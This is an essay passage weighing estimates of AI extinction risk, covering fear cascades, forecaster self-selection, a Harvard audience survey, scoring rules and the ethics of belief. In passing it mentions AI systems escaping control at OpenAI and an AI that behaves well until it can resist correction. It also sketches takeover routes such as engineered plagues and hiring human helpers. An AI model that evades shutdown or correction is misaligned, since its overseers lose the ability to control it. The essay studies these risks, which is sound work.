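Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer who builds computers, is more interested in how fear spreads than in motives. *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026) opens with a prank he played in his first year at university. He and some friends walked into a crowded computer lab, where students were writing term papers, and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran. Several lost work in the week before finals, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they admitted they had made it up.

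Cantrill concludes that the public has to trust experts about technology, and that when experts spread fear, it spreads faster than any evidence that follows. He thinks Coxon probably got his own fear from someone else. As more experts become frightened, people start to treat the number of frightened experts as evidence and stop hearing the ones who disagree.

The prank shows how an audience behaves, but the pranksters knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon believes his warning. Cantrill's point about numbers is better. Agreement among fifty researchers on 10% is good evidence if each studied the problem separately, but if forty-nine of them took the figure from the fiftieth, a reader has only one opinion to go on. Someone outside the field can't easily tell which has happened.

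Lichtenberg calls the mechanism an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Leike's, which said nearly the same thing in 2024, had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about one million. The evidence for extinction can't have changed a hundredfold between February and September 2026, so the size of Coxon's audience is almost no evidence of whether he is right. The cascade doesn't show that he is wrong either, since, as Lichtenberg notes, one can start from a true warning as easily as from a false one.

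Cantrill, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, wants people who make the most extraordinary claims to supply extraordinary evidence. How much evidence they need depends on the probability they start with. To justify moving to 10%, someone who starts at one in 10,000 needs evidence that is about 1,100 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, while someone who starts at 1% needs evidence that is only 11 times more likely. Sagan's maxim is sound, but it doesn't determine which starting point is right.

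Cantrill also objects that engineering takes more than intelligence, because somebody has to act in the physical world, and robots cannot do that work now or, as far as he can see, within the ten years Hubinger allows. When people ask how AI would kill everyone, Coxon mentions attacks on infrastructure and engineered plagues but gives no details. Marcus complains that he has never seen anyone from that camp give a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligence that wanted humans gone would manage to kill all of them. A reader may fairly lower their estimate because of this gap. But the lack of robots is less reassuring than Cantrill suggests, since even in the scenario Seymour sketches mockingly, the AI hires people to do its work.

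Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from other dangers. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe the advocates of doom will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. He may be right about where attention should go, but the need to pay more attention to unemployment doesn't make extinction less likely. Someone who lowers their estimate for that reason has let a preference influence it.

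### Who ends up giving the estimates

None of the sceptics' arguments so far explains why so many well-informed people who seem sane give high estimates. Self-selection might explain it, without assuming that these people are greedy or panicking. People who conclude that the danger is large are more likely to make it their work than people who conclude that it is small. Journalists looking for an expert on AI risk will therefore mostly find people who think the danger is large.

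Suppose 1,000 people study the same evidence and reach honest but different conclusions. Some then go to work on AI safety and others take jobs building AI.

| Estimate reached | All who looked | Go into AI safety | Go to build AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9 | 90 |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average estimate** | **2.7%** | **18.2%** | **1.4%** |

The safety workers' average is nearly seven times the whole group's, although they know nothing the others don't. The AI builders' average is about half the whole group's, for a similar reason. A reader would come away far too worried after asking only the safety workers, or too calm after asking only the builders. Real people also learn on the job, so some of the gap between safety researchers and everybody else may come from knowledge, but we can't tell how much from the averages alone.

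Selection also affects which arguments get developed. Someone who hears the case for doom and thinks it nonsense will rarely spend years writing a rebuttal, while those it convinces do spend years collecting objections and preparing answers. A newcomer then finds a polished reply to every doubt and takes this as a sign of truth, though theologians, Marxists and biologists defending evolution have polished replies too, and a doctrine can acquire them whether or not it is true. The imbalance was probably worse ten years ago. By 2026 the case for doom had prominent and persistent opponents, including Marcus, and anyone could read both sides.

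### An audience at Harvard

Self-selection is easy to see in a small study from March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to a public book talk at Harvard University. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

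About 180 people attended, and 89 of them filled in an anonymous survey both before and after. The main question was how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues had surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reporting the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those researchers, 1,321 answered the question that Kestin and Soares adapted. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

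The Harvard audience and the AI researchers answered different questions, so the tenfold gap between their estimates does not show that the audience was too frightened. The Harvard question assumed that companies would be unimpeded, and the one from Grace and colleagues did not, so a person who expects governments to step in could honestly answer 40% to the first and 5% to the second. The researchers could write in any number, while five of the seven Harvard bands lay above 20%, which may have drawn undecided people upwards. Two and a half years of rapid progress also separated the surveys, so the researchers might have answered differently by 2026. The Harvard respondents were members of the public who had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book whose title says that everyone dies, whereas Grace and colleagues chose researchers by where they had published. A career in AI research may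 select for optimism, as Kestin and Soares point out, because people who think a technology will kill everyone are less likely to spend their lives improving it. If so, the researchers' median of 5% is stronger evidence of concern, because half of a group that leans towards reassurance still said 5% or higher.

After the event, the Harvard median rose into the 60–80% band, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before. Twenty-nine gave a higher answer and six gave a lower one, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median's shift looks large because the bands are wide and it happened to cross from one into the next.

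Newcomers' estimates shifted the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, which is too few people to show a trend. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, after about an hour. People tended to grow more confident as their estimates rose, and Kestin and Soares, who reported the results and one of whom was the speaker, take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a good salesman would produce the same pattern, and so would social pressure in a room where the speaker had just made his case.

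The estimates people gave on arrival may be more revealing than the change. Those who had read a great deal about AI risk did not start with significantly different estimates from those who had read little. If reading raised estimates, the well-read should have arrived with higher ones. The decision to attend seems to explain this group's high estimates better than how much they knew, although 89 volunteers at one lecture are not enough to show whether the same is true of other people.

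### The record of predicted endings

Sceptics can also argue without psychology, by taking what forecasters call the outside view, which means estimating from how often similar things have happened. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine killed far fewer. Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed has been wrong. On this record, the next such prediction deserves very little credence, however clever the argument for it.

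*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, collects some of Yudkowsky's early predictions. Until 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that could rewrite itself. The economy might then plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

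Garfinkel says that he picked the bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thinks AI risk deserves extremely serious attention, so he is arguing only against giving Yudkowsky's confidence special weight. The examples support that argument, but they are weaker evidence that Yudkowsky is too gloomy, because the 2001 forecast was hopeful and he expected his own team to build the machine. In each error, he was certain that something dramatic would happen soon.

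Only survivors can compile the general record of extinction predictions, so they will always find that the predictions failed, however good the forecasters were. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this bias. Even without a correction, the record counts much more heavily against high estimates than low ones. Suppose ten people in succession had each announced a 95% chance of extinction. If they had all been right about the odds, humanity would have had about a one in ten trillion chance of surviving all ten, so we can safely say that such people exaggerate. If each had correctly said 10%, the chance of survival would have been 35%, and our survival would not be very surprising.

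Predictions of lesser disasters avoid this defect, because many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted and could have confirmed that he was right. But a list that includes lesser disasters must also include warnings that came true, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol, which people were given long before they stopped using either. People also disagree about which past warnings most resemble the warnings about AI; the Millerites, for example, reasoned from scripture. Someone who wants a low or high estimate can usually find a list of past warnings that supports it.

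A related objection is that a long argument can seem more probable than it is. Suppose the case for doom has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The conclusion then has a probability of only 33%, and with ten such steps it falls to 11%. People who hear the steps told as a story tend to notice that each is likely but miss how fast the combined probability shrinks. The usual reply is that there are many separate routes to disaster, so one false step doesn't rule it out. How much this raises the probability depends on how the steps and routes are related.

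Long arguments can also fail because a word changes meaning partway through. In Jacobin, Seymour argues that this has happened to "goal". He says researchers use the word to mean that a language model's behaviour follows a regular pattern, then reason as if the goal were a cause inside the machine that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on. Yudkowsky's basement programmers reflect a similar slip, since he was picturing hand-written code, while the AI that arrived took enormous amounts of data and computing power. Both points should lower confidence in the older arguments. But a system that reliably works around attempts to stop it would be dangerous whether or not it has goals in Seymour's stricter sense, and since the summer's escapes at OpenAI, the case for that possibility no longer depends only on the word "goal".

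Doubts of this kind undermine estimates near 100% the most, just as doubt about one's own argument most undermines estimates near zero. They barely change a figure like Hubinger's. A reader who is 80% confident in an argument for 10%, and would otherwise say 5%, still arrives at 9%.

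## The case that no trustworthy number exists

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is a sensible estimate for hope or fear to distort. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has a basis for any particular figure. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments acting on them, because a state should justify limits on people's freedom, and a number alone doesn't do that. If two professors announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before doing anything.

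### Frequency, theory and judgment

One way to justify a probability is to take the outside view, which means basing it on similar cases, known as a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics, where Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For unfriendly AI, the reference classes people have proposed include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on the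 main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out a civilisation, yet astronomers can estimate the chance that one will. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy increases, so they can extrapolate to sizes nobody has seen. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control such an AI.

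That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. By the end, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The reasons they wrote down were speculative, and Narayanan and Kapoor think anybody could have come up with them. One was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

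Such wide disagreement means that many of the estimates must be poor, but some may be better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is also a matter of degree. Since they wrote, incidents such as the summer's escapes at OpenAI have produced a short record of lost control, though not of catastrophe.

### From common events to rare ones

A forecaster's good record on one kind of question doesn't make an unexplained number credible on another. Someone who has called many elections correctly deserves no extra belief when they announce that aliens will land within a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, makes the same point about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. People who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions can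 be badly calibrated on long-term, vague ones.

Rarity makes this worse, because a forecaster can earn an excellent record while overstating rare dangers ten-thousandfold. If a forecaster says 1% for events whose real chance is one in a million, the exaggeration adds only 0.0001 to their Brier penalty each time such an event doesn't happen. On an ordinary question, saying 70% instead of 60% for something that then happens lowers the penalty by 0.07, enough to offset 700 of those exaggerations.

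Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better record. The two differ only slightly, and only on the 1% of events with a probability below 1%, so luck on the other events hides the difference. If ε is the lowest number the second forecaster will give, the average gap in Brier score is of order ε³. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap is proportional to one over the gap squared, which here gives 1/ε⁶, or a trillion when ε is 0.01.

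Their conclusion that nobody could ever detect such exaggeration is too strong, because their example mixes rare events with common ones. Someone who asked only about rare events could catch the exaggerator much sooner. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, at least one would happen about 95% of the time, so if none happened, that would be good evidence that 1% was too high. But distinguishing one in 10,000 from something much smaller would take about 30,000 questions. Even then, skill at predicting volcanoes or bank failures might not extend to superintelligence. The same doubt applies to AI forecasting systems. They match top humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it has yet to be shown how far that success extends.

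Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on the penalty for forecasting zero when the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will sensibly report the higher end of a range. They specify in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, when the median might better express what the person believes. But the mean is the right number to report. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should expect about ten events in a thousand similar cases, which is 1%.

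### A forecast that cannot win

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) starts from Tetlock's method for holding forecasters to account, which is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. He calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the event is the death of all humans.

The trouble is easy to state in symbols. If the true chance of extinction is *p* and a forecaster reports *q*, anyone who is around to work out the Brier penalty will find that it is *q*², because extinction didn't happen. Allowing for the chance that nobody is around, the expected penalty that people can ever observe is

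(1 − *p*)*q*².

This is lowest at *q* = 0 for any *p*. Each year of survival makes a warning look sillier, and if the warning came true, no one would be left to see it proved right. If forecasters care about their reputations, this pushes their estimates down, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor suspect an upward push.

A bet can partly solve the problem if the person who expects doom is paid first. Suppose someone takes $100 now and promises to pay back $111 if humanity is still alive at the deadline. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal only for someone who puts the probability of extinction by then above about 10%. Such a bet can test whether people believe the probabilities they state, but not whether those probabilities are correct.

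Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses, such as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, because people can observe them and might learn something about larger ones from them. Astronomers reason this way from small asteroids to big ones, but the same physics governs all asteroids, and nobody knows whether AI accidents scale in a similar way. An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would cause few small disasters before a large one.

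He also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their total could have been accurate and still misled them, because they had not considered that the demand might come from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, we couldn't tell from a correct P(doom) of 5% whether to worry about a rogue system or an engineered plague.

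Shendruk is blunter and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that estimates of the risk of dying in a plane crash rest on more than a century of aviation data, while for AI extinction there is no data to put into the equations. She adds that combining many experts' hunches only turns several baseless numbers into one. But if each hunch contains a little information and the errors differ, averaging them gives a better estimate, as it does when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox.

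In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) worries about how probability estimates affect politics. He borrows the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's phrase "technologies of hubris" for forecasts that make a dispute about values look technical, so that only people with the approved expertise may take part. Numbers can intimidate people, but so can a Nobel laureate who says "quite likely", and he is harder to argue with because nobody knows how likely he means.

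### Choosing without a number

The classic version of the sceptics' position comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that the most advanced AI may pose an even harder problem, because people can't think of all the possible events.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that critics of numbers still make estimates, but in words. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible" and that suit "a range of possible estimates", which raises the question of what range they mean. The post gives the example of someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand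 if a cyberattack used AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. They give such an attack a 1% chance. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Words like "negligible" and "a bit more worried" would have hidden the inconsistency.

Even people who use neither numbers nor words have to act, and their actions imply a limit on the probability. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* that otherwise happens with probability *p*. Taking the precaution costs *C* for certain, and going without it costs *p* × *L* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

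*p* > *C*/*L*.

The rule comes from 1950s work on weather forecasts. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, still uses it to measure what a forecast is worth to different users. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer has a 30% chance of containing a fault, so a review is worth paying for if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

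Suppose a precaution against unfriendly AI costs 1 unit, is certain to work and would avert a loss of 1,000. It is worth taking if the probability of unfriendly AI is above 0.1%. A minister who turns it down on the grounds that nobody can know the probability makes the same choice as someone whose estimate is below 0.1%. Taking it would match an estimate above 0.1%, and the minister has to do one or the other.

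The minister may decline the precaution without secretly believing that the probability is low. They may value the losses differently, or agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a government must not impose some burdens on contested grounds, even when the calculation favours doing so. They may also want to wait for better evidence, which makes sense if the precaution will still be available later. Other people can examine any of these reasons. The claim that no number is trustworthy counts as much against declining the precaution as against taking it.

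### Precautions that only partly work

Few precautions are certain to work. If one averts only a share *e* of the expected loss, taking it costs *C* plus the remaining *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, and the condition becomes

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the equivalent formula *p* > *C*/(*L* + *C* − *M*), where *M* is the total loss, including the cost of the precaution, if the event happens anyway. If the precaution costs 1 unit and the loss without it is 1,000, the threshold rises quickly as the precaution prevents less of the loss.

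| Share of the loss averted | Worth taking when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% or less | Never |

Two people who both accept Hubinger's 10% could therefore disagree completely about a law if one thinks it would remove a tenth of the danger and the other a thousandth. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general, that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance.

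Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If so, *e* is negative, and no value of *p* could justify the restriction. But their claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented future, with no better reference class or theory behind it than the numbers they reject.

### Giving a range

Someone who finds a single number too precise can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains such interval probabilities with coins. An assessor might say that an event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two flips and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip, which puts its probability between 25% and 50%.

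Scott Alexander thinks a single number is enough. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he points out that the probability of heads is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for one that may be biased in an unknown direction. The number describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. But the difference between the coins matters for later choices, because ten heads in a row should change the estimate a lot for the possibly biased coin and hardly at all for the fair one. A range is one way to warn people that an estimate may change.

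We can use a range by comparing it with the precaution's threshold. The three measures here are invented, the range is the AI experts' 0.25% to 12%, and the catastrophe is still a loss of 1,000 units. A testing office causes a loss of 0.01 units and removes 1% of the danger. Its threshold is 0.1%, below the whole range, so it is worth having whichever estimate is right. A permanent ban on advanced AI causes a loss of 100 units and halves the danger. Its threshold is 20%, above the whole range, so it isn't worth having. A temporary halt also halves the danger but causes a loss of 20 units, so its threshold is 4%, inside the range.

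The range alone can't settle whether to halt. One common rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. If the true probability is 12%, declining the halt has an expected loss 40 units higher than taking it. If the true probability is 0.25%, taking it has an expected loss about 19 units higher than declining. The rule therefore favours the halt, and it always gives the same answer as acting on the ordinary average of the two ends, here about 6%. But 0.25% and 12% differ by a factor of 48, so someone could just as plausibly take the middle to be the point a factor of about seven from each end. That point is 1.7%, which favours declining.

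### Where a wish can hide

People can reach the conclusion they prefer by citing one end of the range, without changing or misreporting any estimate. Someone who wants AI development to continue can say that the risk may be as low as 0.25%, and someone who wants it to stop can say that it may be as high as 12%.

Experiments suggest that people do read ranges this way. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought more likely, even after controlling for numeracy and reasoning ability. The effect shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear (with a graph, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*). *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes another experiment, in which Americans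 read that a chemical in drinking water most likely caused cancer in one person in a million, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to ten. About half took the highest figure as correct.

Forecasters have their own reason to prefer ranges. Using mock intelligence reports, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic found in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (2010) that decision-makers looking back tended to blame a forecaster less, and to find the source more credible, when the forecast had been a range. A range as wide as 0.1% to 50% is rarely useful for making a decision, even though the forecaster who gives it will almost never look foolish.

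### Policies that hold up across the range

Measures that are cheap, useful in many situations and easy to reverse tend to be worth taking across any reasonable range of probabilities. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds research into how people might lose control, which it considers a safeguard in itself, even though it finds such scenarios only weakly plausible so far. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent investigation and precautions.

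That argument doesn't show how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues warn that an appeal to catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any precaution, and that badly designed rules can favor large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. Halts, licensing and strict limits on openly available models have serious drawbacks and disputed effects, so the probability needed to justify them falls within the range or above it. Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong makes sense only near the bottom of the range.

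Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is stricter than asking for policies that are worthwhile across the range. Their test would rule out any precaution that, like fire insurance, is worthwhile only if the danger is real. In practice, governments would be acting on the bottom of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, which is why they leave aside ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. A burden of proof is a legitimate rule for deciding what a government may do, but it is not evidence that the probability is low.

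For measures whose thresholds fall inside the range, Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what would prompt a change of course. Their examples include AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided and AI automating more than half of AI research. A government that has published such triggers will find it harder to move to the convenient end of the range when one is met.

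## The case that stakes and resolve may properly shape belief

People who give low estimates, high estimates or none at all mostly agree that wanting an outcome is no reason to think it likely, but some philosophers reject all or part of this. William James thought that believing something can help make it true, and Richard Rudner thought that how serious a mistake would be affects what a scientist should accept. If arguments like theirs apply to unfriendly AI, a low estimate could be proper even if it expresses a wish.

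### The shipowner and the climber

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician Clifford imagined a shipowner who doubts that his old emigrant ship is seaworthy and who knows an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that she has survived many voyages and storms, trusts in Providence and watches her sail with a light heart. She sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths even though his belief was sincere, because he acquired it by stifling his doubts, and thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralised version of evidentialism, the view that evidence should determine belief.

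The shipowner sounds like someone who infers that AI won't end humanity because humanity has survived so long. Clifford's second example is about alarm, in which agitators on an island accuse members of a religious group of stealing children and a commission finds the accused innocent. Clifford condemns the agitators too, although they were sincere, because they listened to prejudice when a fair inquiry would have corrected them. He is harshest on people who avoid books that might unsettle their beliefs, as Gowers admits to having done.

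Clifford's rule doesn't favour low probability estimates. Someone without enough evidence can decline to believe that AI will kill everyone, but putting the chance at one in a million is a strong claim that needs evidence of its own.

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James replied to Clifford that the aims of believing truths and avoiding errors conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who keeps his soldiers out of battle forever to avoid wounds. He argued that a person who would rather miss a truth than risk an error is also obeying a passion, the fear of being fooled, and he saw no proof that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear".

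William James held that passion may decide what a person believes only where evidence can't, and only if the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. It is forced if there is no third option; the choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because a person can stay at home. It is momentous if the stakes are high and the opportunity may never come again, as with an invitation to join a polar expedition.

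Whether AI will cause human extinction is a momentous question, and many people find both answers live. But the question isn't forced if belief comes in degrees, because anyone can answer 10% or 3%. James paid little attention to degrees because he measured belief by willingness to act, and many acts are all or nothing. A man either proposes marriage or doesn't, but he can propose while thinking it 70% likely that the marriage will be happy.

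James also made an exception for facts about nature, where people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth" and can usually wait for evidence. Whether a given training method produces safe goals is a fact of that kind. He still welcomed passion in the search, since he thought the best investigator was eager for one result and equally nervous about being deceived. But that eagerness should guide only the choice of what to investigate and shouldn't decide the conclusion.

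James cared most about beliefs that help to make themselves true. His best-known example comes from "The Sentiment of Rationality", an essay in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*, and Lee quotes the passage in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*. A climber in the Alps can escape only by a terrible leap, and has no evidence that he can make it. Confidence steadies his feet. But if he has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to act on an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls.

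Suppose such a climber has an 80% chance of survival when he is confident and a 40% chance when he is afraid. Either estimate is accurate if it matches his state of mind, so Clifford has no reason to object if the man works up his courage and then believes his chance is 80%. James and Clifford disagree only if the climber has to feel certain of success to get the 80%. He then overestimates his chance of survival by 20 percentage points but raises it by 40, and it would be pedantic to tell him not to.

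But James chose a case in which overestimating the odds can do no harm, because the leap is the only way out. Suppose the climber could also wait for a rescue party, with a 90% chance of survival. If he is certain that he can clear the gap, he will jump, even though his real chance is only 80%. With an accurate estimate, he would wait. People deciding what to do about AI also have several options, so they need an accurate estimate.

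### A train full of passengers

The leap depends on one man's nerve, but the outcome with AI depends on millions of people, and one person's confidence hardly affects it. Even on the generous assumption that the risk would fall from 10% to 5% if ten million people all became confident, each person's share of the reduction would be one in 200 million. Someone who lowered their own estimate to 5% because confidence helps would be counting on everyone else's confidence as well as their own.

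James also gives an example about groups, in which a few robbers can loot a whole train because they can count on one another, while each passenger fears being shot before anybody backs him up. If each passenger believed the others would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. AI companies may be in a similar position if each would slow down as long as the others did.

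The belief that helps these passengers is about what the others will do, not whether all will be well. If they had agreed on a signal and practised it, they would have evidence for that belief and wouldn't need faith. A treaty with inspections could give AI companies similar evidence about each other.

Confidence can also discourage people from acting. A passenger who is sure that everyone else will rise against the robbers can stay seated, avoid the bullets and still keep his wallet. One who is sure that the robbers will fail has even less reason to move. In Clifford's story, the shipowner relied on confidence instead of having the ship overhauled. Confidence may help a climber jump across a gap, but it doesn't repair a ship, and most proposed protections against unfriendly AI, such as testing and research, are more like the repair.

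Despair can also stop this work, because few people will try to prevent a disaster they are sure will happen. Anyone who wanted the public to hold whichever belief produced the most effort would therefore need an honest estimate of how close the situation was to hopeless, and how much work remained, before choosing that belief.

### What a scientist accepts

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that making value judgments is part of doing science. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. He held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had required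 themselves to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

Inductive risk is the philosophical term for the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. It affects the standard for accepting the hypothesis but not its probability. An inspector who is 98% confident that the buckles are sound and 98% confident that the drug is harmless could pass the buckles and reject the drug. Two researchers could both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and still disagree about whether to call AI safe, because they require different degrees of certainty to use the word. Rudner's argument does not support the shipowner, who needed more evidence of safety because there were families on board.

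The philosopher Richard Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from this argument in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He describes a batch of polio vaccine from which scientists have tested a sample and found no active virus. Whether they should accept that the whole batch is safe depends on whether a doctor will inject it into children or a vet will inject it into pet monkeys, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. A standard strict enough for children would make the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a single probability instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let the doctor and the vet each weigh it against their own losses.

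Jeffrey also objected to always planning for the worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the rule with the smallest maximum loss, and had shown that, under weak conditions, this amounts to assuming the least favourable starting probabilities. Since people fear different things, each would have to assume that the world is arranged as badly as possible for them in particular. Jeffrey says that planning for the worst case and planning for the best case both presuppose that nature is sensitive to human likes and dislikes. He conceded that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but he had no account of when.

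Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses, including those about probabilities, isn't a scientist's job. He admitted that his view faced difficulties that might be fatal. For example, it needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and it doesn't much resemble ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism without giving their probability.

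Later writers on inductive risk have replied that scientists make value judgements before they have any probability to report. Douglas notes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers tried to reserve the justification of hypotheses for reason and evidence, but could not keep values out of it completely. To estimate how often AI agents escape human control, for instance, a researcher must first decide whether an agent that ignored one instruction and then stopped counts as an escape. Since including doubtful cases risks a false alarm and excluding them risks missing a danger, the researcher may reasonably ask which error would be worse.

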